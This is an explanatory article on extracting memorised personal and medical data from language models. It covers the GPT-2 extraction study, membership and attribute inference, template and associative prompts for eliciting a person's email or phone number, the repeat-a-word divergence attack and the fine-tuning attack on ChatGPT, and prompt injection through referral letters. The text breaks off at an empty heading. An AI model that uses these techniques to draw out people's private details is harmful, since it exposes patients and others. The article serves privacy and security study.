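# Data extraction attacks on language models that handle personal and medical information

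## What is a data extraction attack, and where does the private data sit?

A data extraction attack is an attempt to recover private information from a machine-learning system, usually by sending it questions and studying the replies. In a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, the information can come from the training data or the context data. The training data is the text developers used to build the model. The context data is the text the model receives while it works, including instructions, the conversation so far, and documents that the surrounding software has looked up. Hospitals and companies now use language models to remove names from documents and to answer questions about patients, so personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers, passes through both kinds of data. Health information about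 an identifiable patient is protected health information (PHI) under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Security researchers also use "extraction" to mean copying a model's abilities, which a rival does by training a new model on the original's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups both kinds of attack together. Copying abilities takes a company's intellectual property, whereas data extraction reveals private information such as a person's phone number or diagnosis.

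### How a model comes to store exact text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of those steps:

$$\Pr(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The software writes by picking a likely next token, appending it to the text and repeating. Each token's probability depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights.

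In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as a hospital's discharge letters or examples of how an assistant should answer. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and the context shapes each answer without changing them.

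This procedure does not separate general knowledge of English from one person's phone number. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to the training task would be to memorise which token follows every opening in the training text. Real models memorise far less than that on average, but they do memorise some strings. Carlini (2020) gives an example in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. A model will normally continue "Mary had a little" with "lamb", but it might produce "wombat" if one training document repeats the line many times with that word. A model can memorise an address in the same way if a document repeats it many times.

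According to earlier work reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition, model size and the amount of context the attacker supplies are among the strongest influences on memorisation. Repeated fragments matter as well as exact copies of a whole record. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the sequences that a model memorised were those whose eight-token fragments recurred more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Hospital charts contain many repeated fragments because staff often copy the same history from one visit's note into the next.

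An attacker cannot always extract the text a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For 68.5% of the book, the model gave the exact wording a higher probability than any comparable passage of a newer book by the same author. Yet an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could expect to generate only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the rest was so improbable that generating it at a thousand queries a second would take several times the age of the universe.

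It is also a mistake to count predictable text as memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which supplies 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether the model produces the next 50. Shorter targets are less reliable. When Cooper and colleagues asked for only 10 tokens of Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of training passages correctly, but the false-positive rate, based on articles written after its training ended, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction therefore needed no memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. In medical text, "patient denies chest pain" is so predictable that a model reveals nothing about any patient by writing it, but a correct ten-digit phone number is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

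### The GPT-2 demonstration

In December 2020, Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of a data extraction attack by looking for strings that GPT-2 predicted abnormally well. Earlier attacks had worked on small models under artificial training conditions, or for attackers who already knew the secret they were looking for. The GPT-2 attack worked even though the model's training loss (its average prediction error on training text) was only about 10% below its loss on new text. Many people had believed that a large model with such a small gap would not leak its training data, but the average can be close even if the model predicts a few training strings far better than the rest.

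"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes an attack on GPT-2. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from the model, using three methods, and ranked them by six measures of memorisation. One measure compared the model's confidence in a passage with how well a file-compression program could shrink it. Text that GPT-2 predicts easily but that compresses badly may have been memorised. The researchers then picked 1,800 candidates and checked them by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. Forty-six contained the names of individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people.

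The researchers considered extracted text more serious the fewer training documents contained it. Some of the text came from a single document, including the usernames of six people in an online chat. A separate test used web links that one document repeated many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version, given the same prompt, reproduced none.

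All of this text was already public, and the researchers collected whatever the model produced rather than targeting a specific person, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could find a particular patient's information. The count of 604 is also low, because nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. Extracted text can be wrong about people, too. In one sample, GPT-2 described a real murder from 2013 but attributed it to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting.

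Later work studied deployed chat models, beginning with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), and then turned to context data. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy research had focused too narrowly on training data, and adds what users type and what the system retrieves to the list of data at risk. In a hospital, these two sources may well hold the most sensitive text.

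### One patient record in two systems

An invented patient record might read, "Ingrid Halloran, 64, patient number 7730418, keeps bees on the island of Skerra. Admitted 3 April with acute porphyria." Porphyria is a rare metabolic disorder.

The hospital wants to share its notes with outside researchers, so it first de-identifies them, using a redaction model to find identifying details and software to mask them. The note now reads "[NAME], 64, patient number [ID], keeps bees on [PLACE]. Admitted [DATE] with acute porphyria." The shared copy looks fairly safe, but the redaction model received the original, and the model's supplier may have logged it. If the hospital also used the note to train the model, with a member of staff marking "Ingrid Halloran" as something to find, then her name was part of the training data and may have left a trace in the weights.

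The second system is an assistant that answers doctors' questions. The hospital may have fine-tuned it on old notes, including Halloran's. Perhaps more often, it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and gives the results to the model before it answers. The store holds her note and usually an embedding of it, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and lets the software search by similarity. When a doctor asks about her, the software puts the full note into the prompt, so the model can repeat it word for word without having memorised it.

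| Where the record may remain | How it gets there | What removing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training or fine-tuning on the note | Retraining without it, or an approximate method of "unlearning" |
| Prompt | A user pastes the note, or the software adds it | Nothing further once the session ends, unless another component saved a copy |
| Search store | The hospital indexes its notes | Deleting the note and its embedding |
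| Memory | The assistant saves facts from earlier conversations | Deleting the entry and any summary that drew on it |
| Logs and caches | The hospital or a supplier keeps requests and answers | Deletion by everyone who holds a copy |

Protecting one of these places does little for the others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that privacy guarantees for a model's weights are insufficient while the store, prompt logs, cache or memory remain exposed. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much one record can change the resulting model, so it addresses only the first row.

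Private data is more exposed when an assistant acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes how agents draw on many data sources, keep information between sessions and work with delegated permissions. A doctor's agent might be able to reach everything the doctor can. Agents also read text written by strangers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many attacks to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the operator or user.

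### Four ways to attack the same record

A data extraction attack recovers the private content itself. Three other attacks are often discussed alongside it, and they differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the target before querying the model.

| Attack | What the attacker knows beforehand | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Perhaps nothing, perhaps Halloran's name or the opening of her note | Text from the note, such as her patient number |
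| Membership inference | The note, or something close to it | Whether it was in the training data or the search store |
| Attribute inference | Her name, age, island and hobby | A missing detail, such as her diagnosis |
| Re-identification | The redacted note, plus a newspaper item about a beekeeper on Skerra | That the note is about Halloran |

Membership inference can cause harm even though the attacker already holds the record, because membership itself can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on porphyria patients' records, then confirming that Halloran's admission note was in the training data reveals her diagnosis, even if the attacker's copy of the note leaves it out. Membership inference can also be part of an extraction attack. The extraction attack on GPT-2 used it to separate memorised passages from ordinary output.

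Attribute inference is harder to interpret, because a correct answer need not come from the record. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reviews work showing that language models can infer age, location and occupation from indirect clues in a text. Similarly, a model that suggests porphyria after reading a list of symptoms may be drawing on general medical knowledge. To show a leak, an experiment has to compare the model's success with what somebody could infer from the same clues without access to Halloran's data. Re-identification may not involve attacking a model, since a search engine may be enough to identify the person described in a redacted note.

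An attacker's prior knowledge also has a large effect on extraction. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with a few words of web text. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of them from the same few words, but it did reliably reproduce nearly all of them when given all the text that preceded the passage in the original document. An experiment that gives the attacker the first half of Halloran's note is therefore much better evidence of what a former employee who kept a copy could extract than of what a stranger could.

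### Access to the model, and two measures of success

A black-box attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, like any member of the public using a chat service. A white-box attacker can also inspect the model's weights or internal states, as anyone who downloads an open model can. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. Black-box access also varies. The GPT-2 attack used the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens, which only some services return.

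Researchers often score membership inference by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the attacker's positive findings that are correct. It can be very low even when the AUROC is high.

Suppose an attacker tests 1,010 people against a hospital's model, and only 10 of them had records in the training data. The attack flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 50 of the other 1,000. The AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 10 with each of the 1,000, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 7,600 pairs, the attack flags only the person whose records were in the training data, and in 100 it flags only the other person. The remaining 2,300 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (7,600 + 1,150) / 10,000, or 0.875. The PPV is 8 / 58, about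 14%.

The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of true cases in the pool, TPR for the share of true cases that the attack flags and FPR for the share of false cases that it flags, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If half of the pool had been true cases, the same attack would have had a PPV of 94%, and its AUROC would still have been 0.875. Most experiments used balanced pools like this when *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was published. The paper proposed a PPV-based measure for the more realistic case in which few candidates are members.

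An average score such as AUROC can also hide whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommended counting how many members an attack finds when it is allowed almost no false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives an example from an image classifier, in which a crude attack had a higher AUROC than a more careful one, 0.60 against 0.56. But at one false alarm per thousand non-members, the crude attack found 0.1% of the members and the careful one found 3.3%.

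They also tested a stronger attack on a classifier whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting. The attack's average PPV fell from 91% when one candidate in ten was a member to 67% when one in a hundred was. The test used pictures rather than patient notes, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but PPV would still fall as members became rarer. A low PPV weakens any claim about a particular person, but Jebreel and Sánchez note that uncertain positives can still give an attacker targets for further investigation. In the hospital example, the attack narrows the list from 1,010 names to 58.

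## Why are redaction tools and medical assistants attractive targets?

Extracting one private fact from a language model can take thousands of queries and a lot of checking, and most models that companies run contain little worth that effort. Redaction models and medical assistants are more attractive targets because much of the information they process is private.

Customers of a redaction service upload documents that somebody has already judged too sensitive to share, so an attacker who gets in does not have to search for the valuable files. A service with fifty hospital customers also brings together records that would otherwise sit behind fifty separate logins. A medical assistant can do the same within one hospital, since its search store may include notes from every department. UpGuard's *The State of AI Data Leaks* (2025) reviewed suppliers' public privacy disclosures and found that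 over 40% of the suppliers it classed as critical use AI to process personal data.

Both kinds of system also need the raw text. A storage company can keep an encrypted file without reading it, but a redaction model cannot find "Ingrid Halloran" in text it cannot read, and an assistant cannot tell a doctor about her porphyria if someone has removed the diagnosis from the note. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, gives the common advice to stop secrets on the user's own laptop, before they reach any model. This advice is harder to follow with medical notes. Simple pattern-matching may be enough to catch a password, but a hospital often needs a redaction model to catch a patient's name in a doctor's free text, and that model has to process the name. The hospital can run the model on its own machines to keep the original note from an outside supplier, but it then has to protect the model's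 weights and logs itself.

Outsiders can often supply the text that these systems process. Anyone who subscribes to a commercial redaction service has black-box access to its model, since they can submit text and see which words it masks. Medical assistants may read messages from patients and referral letters from other clinics, so an attacker could attempt a prompt injection by writing instructions into a letter, without logging in to the hospital's system.

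Redaction tools may also be attractive targets because people trust them. Security staff may see a redaction model as part of the hospital's protection, and so examine its weights and logs less closely than the patient database. A research team that would never publish its patient notes might publish a redaction model trained on them, even though the model may leak some of the names it learned from. At least one attacker has disguised malware as a privacy tool. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer disclosed a malicious project called "privacy-filter" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The project posed as an OpenAI model and contained a trojan (malware hidden in something that looks harmless), according to Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026). The attack targeted developers who downloaded the files, and it did not extract data from a model. The attacker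 may have expected developers to trust a privacy tool, or may just have wanted to use OpenAI's name.

### Who might attack, and what they would want

The attackers described here are hypothetical, but each would have an obvious reason to try.

Halloran's nephew expects to inherit her house and wants to know how ill she is. He needs only that one fact, and he already knows her name, her age, her hobby and roughly when she was in hospital. A former spouse in a custody dispute would be in a similar position. Such knowledge helps an attacker write the prompt and check the answer, so even an unreliable attack might be useful to a relative who can rule out the wrong guesses.

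A hospital billing employee can see patient numbers, admission dates and procedure codes, but perhaps not the doctors' notes. She might be curious about a neighbour, or somebody might offer her money for the notes. If all staff use the same assistant, she may only have to ask it for them. *Data Leakage*, a blog post by the security company CrowdStrike, explains that a language model cannot enforce who should see which document. If the permissions on the original files do not carry over to the search store, the assistant can show her notes her role would not normally let her open.

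Another patient who uses the same hospital chatbot as Halloran might try to extract data from it, out of curiosity or to show that the hospital is careless. This person starts with much less information and may not know that she exists. They could easily pass off the attempt as an ordinary question.

If a redaction company trained its model on customers' documents, one customer might use the service to try to learn about other customers' data. That customer can submit as many documents as the subscription allows. For example, a law firm could compare how the model treats different names to try to find out whether a particular person appears in an opponent's files.

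Criminals can use names with matching identity numbers for fraud, and diagnoses for blackmail. Extracting these records through a model is slow, as the GPT-2 attack showed, whereas an unprotected database might give a thief every record in one download. Criminals who want records in bulk will therefore probably prefer to attack the servers around a model. Extraction makes more sense for someone who wants a particular fact about a particular person.

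### Health in ChatGPT

Many people already discuss their health with general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026, more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, for health advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). By July, more than 300 million people a week asked it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Many of them have probably never connected a medical record. Connecting one became much easier on 23 July, when OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan.

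According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, users can connect Apple Health or Android's Health Connect, which collect readings from phones, watches and fitness apps. They can also connect patient portals at supported US hospital systems and accounts at the healthcare companies One Medical and Function Health. The connected data can include medical records, test results, prescriptions and vital signs. Users can add their current conditions, medicines and family history, so an account may also contain facts about relatives who never agreed to share them. More than one company may handle the records. For the first version, in January, OpenAI obtained them through a partner called b.well, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

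That first version was available to a limited group of users and had a separate space for health conversations. OpenAI found that more than 70% of these users' health-related conversations took place outside that space, and it dropped the separation in July. ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, for instance to account for an allergy when it suggests a restaurant.

At launch, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using the records. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins (add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services), according to an earlier version of the same OpenAI help page. That setting defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", which probably lets ChatGPT read a record without asking each time. Health details can therefore enter an unrelated conversation, where the user may also have pasted text from a stranger.

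Copies of medical records can also remain after a user disconnects a hospital from ChatGPT. OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. Conversations that use the records can also create memories, which ChatGPT uses to personalise later chats. OpenAI does not create memories directly from the synced data, and a user can turn memory off or confine it to one project.

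OpenAI changed its training policy within four months of the launch. In July it promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind ChatGPT, on connected records or any conversation that used them, whatever the user's settings. The promise was still on its help page at the start of November. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, limits the promise to the synced data. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from it, to improve its models.

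Suppose Halloran connects her hospital record and asks what her porphyria result means. OpenAI will not train its foundation models on the result from the hospital. But it may train them on her question and ChatGPT's answer, which both contain the diagnosis, unless she has turned off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". A later model might not memorise a diagnosis from a single conversation. The July promise protected her conversation automatically, but now she has to check that the setting is off.

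### Does HIPAA apply to the user's copy?

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", such as healthcare providers and insurers, and to "business associates", the contractors that handle health information for them. According to the US health department's *FAQs* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2019), if a patient tells a hospital to send her records to an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA no longer protects the information once the app has received it.

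Health in ChatGPT fits that description. OpenAI says the service is not intended for clinical use, and it does not offer a Business Associate Agreement, the contract in which a supplier accepts duties under HIPAA. Halloran's record is therefore PHI in the hospital's system but not in her ChatGPT account.

In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) interviewed Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief health AI officer, who supports patients' use of such tools. Dale said that clinicians are usually reluctant to put a patient's records into a consumer chatbot during a visit because HIPAA does not cover it, and that very few consumers read the policies that explain whether a company stores their conversations or trains on them. OpenAI's policy had changed by late November, so even a patient who had read it carefully in September, when the interview took place,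 would have been out of date.

Some other laws do apply. AvMed, a health insurer, explains that most third-party apps fall under the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission can act against deception, for example when a company shares personal data after promising in its privacy policy not to. Because this protection depends partly on what the company promised, users have less protection if the company weakens its policy. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information may count as "consumer health data" under laws in Washington state and Nevada. It says it does not sell personal data, but it may disclose the data to suppliers, such as hosting and customer service companies, or to meet a legal obligation.

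OpenAI sells separate products to healthcare organisations, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it says support HIPAA compliance. In November it added plugins that work across healthcare software and agents that can operate a computer (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A hospital that uses these products is still legally required to protect its records. An agent that can reach several of the hospital's systems would be more useful to an attacker who controlled it.

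### The record of real incidents

Most of the known incidents involve ordinary security failures in the systems around a model. UpGuard scanned the internet and found more than 600 AI systems configured for public access, which exposed any data stored on them. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, including some at large technology companies. The exposed material could include training datasets and sometimes the raw data behind them, which anyone who found it could have downloaded without having to recover it from a model's weights.

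Phone apps have similar problems. AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store* describes Firehound, the security group CovertLabs' public catalogue of data that apps have left exposed. In January 2026 it listed 198 iOS apps, and badly built AI apps were leaking the data of millions of users. These surveys show how much data was exposed, but they don't prove that criminals found it.

An experiment by the security firm Dragos provides better evidence of actual theft. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI providers. Each prompt contained different fake secrets, so Dragos could trace a stolen secret to the provider that had received it. Attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three providers. The fake secrets included access keys for Amazon's cloud service, and McDaniel reports that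 attackers tested stolen keys within hours.

Some of those prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, under which a provider agrees not to keep the text, but this did not prevent the theft. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI providers, has removed three providers. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention is only a promise. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he works for GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting exposed secrets. The experiment supports his conclusion, but it does not show how common such thefts are across the industry.

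A hospital that sends unredacted notes to an outside provider runs the same kind of risk, because an attacker who can read one customer's prompts may be able to read another's. But Dragos planted credentials, not patient records, and the attackers took them from the providers rather than getting a model to reveal them.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone extracting patient data from a language model to steal it. This is some evidence that such thefts are rare, and it fits the expectation that bulk thieves will choose easier methods. It is weaker evidence about people like the nephew or the billing employee, because someone who learns a single diagnosis has no reason to publish it, and their queries may look like normal use in the hospital's logs. Even if the diagnosis became public, the hospital might have trouble telling whether it came from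 a model, a stolen file or a colleague who mentioned it.

Hospitals could adapt the Dragos method to trace leaks. They could invent patients and put one in the training data, another in the search store and a third in the prompt logs. If an outsider later mentioned one of them, the hospital would know which source had leaked, but it would still have to establish whether the attacker had used the model or copied the files.

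## How are memorised personal details drawn out of a language model?

An attacker can only give a language model some text and read what it writes next, because the model has no function for searching its training data. To extract a memorised detail, the attacker must therefore find a prompt that the detail is likely to follow. Someone who has part of the original document can use the words that came before the detail in training, while a stranger may have to sample text at random.

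### Sampling without a target

The technique that requires the least knowledge is to let the model write freely and search the output. The attacker prompts the model many times with a short piece of ordinary text or with nothing. If the model has memorised a passage well, it gives each next token in that passage a probability close to 1. Most samples never enter such a passage, but when one happens to reproduce the first few words, the model will probably reproduce the rest, including any phone number in it.

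*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* measured how much memorised text could be extracted from several open models, including GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The researchers prompted GPT-J with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens, then searched known training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They found 591,475 distinct matches, and more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The earlier attack on GPT-2, in which researchers checked the output by hand, had confirmed 604.

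Only 0.22% of GPT-J's output was memorised, and most memorised text is not personal. An attacker who wants contact details can improve the odds, without knowing anything about the people involved, by prompting the model with the start of a document that usually contains them. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J an email header with every field left blank. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from the US energy company Enron. The most probable continuation of a blank header is an email, which often contains addresses. The researchers sent 5,000 of these prompts in each of three runs. On average, the replies in a run contained 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron training emails. The attack was black-box and did not use token probabilities.

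### Plausible addresses and verified leaks

Each run of GPT-J produced an average of 4,963 distinct strings in the form of an email address, of which the 374 verified addresses made up 7.5%. Some of the rest were probably invented. Others may have been real addresses from parts of the Pile that the researchers did not check, so 374 is a minimum. An attacker without a copy of the training data could not check which of the 4,963 strings appeared in it.

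Other models and prompts produced an even larger gap between the number of strings generated and the number that were real. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B sentences that lead up to an email address, it generated an average of 1,632 distinct address-like strings per run, of which 27 were in the Enron data. It also generated 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were in the data. Counting every well-formed string as a leak would have overstated the email result about sixtyfold.

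A model may produce a verified email address without having memorised it. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname, so a model could guess one correctly by combining a common name with the company's domain. The person's real address is exposed either way. Phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation because they follow no such pattern. GPT-J produced an average of 76 verified phone numbers per run from the blank header.

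People whose details occurred many times were most at risk. Across all seven models and every type of prompt, the researchers recovered only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. An address in an email signature can easily reach 50 occurrences, since every reply quotes it again. Larger models also leaked more. In the Pythia family, whose members share the same training data and design, the researchers used the blank header to recover 6 addresses per run from the version with 160 million weights and 263 from the version with 1.4 billion.

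Knowing more of the training data did not always help. When prompted with the first twelve words of a real training email, GPT-J produced 413 verified addresses per run, not many more than with the blank header, though phone numbers rose from 76 to 180. But those twelve words came from the top of the email, which could be far from the address or phone number.

### Asking about a particular person

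To extract a chosen person's details, an attacker can use a template, a sentence that names the person and breaks off where the detail should come. If the training data often placed the person's name near an address, the model may assign that address a higher probability after the name, even in a sentence that was not in the training data. The effect is weaker when the template is worded differently from the original documents.

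*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this and other kinds of prior knowledge help, also using GPT-J and the Enron emails. An existing test set covered 3,333 people but only 404 email domains (the part after the @ sign), so an attacker who had seen a few examples could often guess the domain. The researchers therefore kept one person per domain and removed unclear names, which left 372 people. The attacker knew details of 64 and tried to extract the email addresses of the other 308.

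The four templates recovered between 0.3% and 3.9% of the addresses, with one query per person and the model always choosing the most probable next token. The best template, which succeeded for about 12 of 308 people, imitated the lines that email software inserts above a quoted message. These lines occur throughout the Enron data.

### Using known details to elicit another

An attacker who knows more than a person's name can add the other details to the prompt. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this an associative attack, which uses facts such as a name and an employer to help elicit another fact about the same person. For Halloran, the nephew could add her age, her island and her bees. Each detail makes the prompt more like her note and less like text about anyone else with her name, which should make the rest of her note more probable. But the added details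 also give the model more to reason from, so a correct answer might be inferred rather than memorised.

An attacker can also use details about other people. In one of the *PII-Scope* attacks, the prompt listed several people's names with their real addresses before it named the target. A language model tends to continue a pattern in its prompt, so these examples make it more likely to write an address next. They also make the prompt more similar to the Enron emails. The best single query recovered 8.1% of the targets' addresses. Another attack began with text that had preceded somebody else's address in the training data, and its best single query recovered 8.8%. Both attacks worked less well when the researchers replaced the real material with invented material. A hospital employee who can open some patients' files, but not Halloran's, would have real material of this kind.

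Nakka and colleagues also tried a white-box attack, which uses access to the model's weights. They used the 64 known people to train a "soft prompt", a sequence of numbers that goes into the model in place of words, and put it before each target's name. The best single query with this prompt also recovered 8.1%, so in this experiment access to the weights helped the attacker no more than a good choice of examples did.

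### The exact text that preceded the secret

The strongest prompt is usually the passage that came immediately before the secret in the training data, because training made the secret more probable after exactly those words. A longer passage works better because fewer documents contain it. The word "email" could precede any of thousands of addresses, but a whole paragraph about a particular meeting may precede only one. In the *PII-Scope* test, prompting with five tokens of the original text recovered 1.0% of the addresses, compared with 13.0% for 50 tokens and 21.4% for 150.

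Few outsiders have that text, but anyone with a redacted copy of a document has most of the words around the removed details. Attackers may therefore also try to make a model fill in masked text.

### One query or hundreds

Most of these results come from a single query per person, and a real attacker would probably try again. When the software samples each token at random according to its probability, the same prompt can produce a different answer every time. If the chance of producing the right address in one attempt is $p$, the chance of producing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

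$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of outputting a particular address on each attempt, the address has a 92% chance of appearing within 256 attempts, compared with only about 0.3% if the chance per attempt is one in 100,000. Repeated attempts therefore mainly help to extract details that the model has memorised fairly well but that are not its most likely output.

Nakka and colleagues repeated their attacks by sampling several answers or varying the prompt. They then fine-tuned GPT-J with two passes over 80% of the Enron email text and ran the attacks again.

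| What the attacker supplies | Queries per person | Original GPT-J, best single query | Original GPT-J, all queries | Fine-tuned GPT-J, best single query | Fine-tuned GPT-J, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name in a template | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| The name, plus other people's names and addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 27.9% | 60.4% |
| The name, plus text that preceded another person's address | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 62.3% |
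| The exact text that preceded the target's address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 73.1% |

Two of the single-query figures are lower than those given earlier, apparently because the repeated tests sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The paper also gives two values, 39.0% and 33.6%, for the exact-text attack on the original model after all queries. The number of queries differs between rows, so the table does not strictly rank the methods.

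Fine-tuning helped the attacker who knew least the most. Given only a name, this attacker used 256 queries to recover 14.0% of the addresses from the original model and 58.1% from the fine-tuned one. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore expose them to people who have never seen them. However, GPT-J had already been trained on the Enron emails, so this experiment measured the effect of training on them again. A model fine-tuned on records that were not in its pretraining data might leak less.

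The "all queries" columns also make the attacks look more useful than they are. An attack counted as successful if the right address appeared anywhere among the guesses, which could number several hundred, and the attacker still has to pick it out. The attacker may be able to do this with email addresses by writing to them and seeing who replies, but the nephew has no similar way to test a list of possible diagnoses.

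An attacker who can confirm correct answers can use them to improve later attempts. In another experiment, the researchers added each round's successes to the examples used to train the soft prompt. The average success rate rose from 4–7% after the first round to 8–11% after the tenth, depending on the template.

Phone numbers were much harder to extract than email addresses. In a separate test on 436 people, prompting the original model with a template containing the person's name recovered 0.5% of the phone numbers (about two) after 256 queries. Prompting with the exact text that preceded the number recovered 11.7%. Email addresses often contain part of the person's name and phone numbers don't, so the model probably guessed some of the email addresses. Patient numbers are more like phone numbers in this respect.

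### What the divergence attack showed in 2023

GPT-J is a base model, trained only to continue text. Developers train chat models further on conversations and on people's ratings of answers, so these models usually respond to a fragment of a document with a helpful reply instead of continuing it. In 2023, this made ChatGPT look much safer than the open models. When researchers gave the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo random fragments of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages they could match to text from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

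The divergence attack showed that the chat model had also memorised a lot of text. The researchers asked it to repeat one word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then "diverged" and wrote unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was training data, occasionally with personal details. The model produced memorised text at about 150 times the rate it did with ordinary prompts. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. The later version of their paper gives the count as 27,171.

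Nobody has fully explained why the model diverged. One plausible reason is that a long run of a single word looks nothing like the conversations used in chat training, so the model reverts to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Chat training had made memorised text an unlikely answer to ordinary questions, but it had not removed the text from the weights.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it that November. The later version of their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attack no longer works and describes a second one. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers train ChatGPT on their own examples, to make it continue documents instead of chatting. The altered model produced training data in more than 23% of attempts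 and could reconstruct particular news articles and books. This attack is harder to block because customers have legitimate reasons to change how a model answers.

A divergence attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered far fewer examples, 23 for $113. All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to what current chat models leak. The experiments are still a good reason not to treat a refusal, or a low rate of leakage in normal use, as evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

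### Attacks in another language

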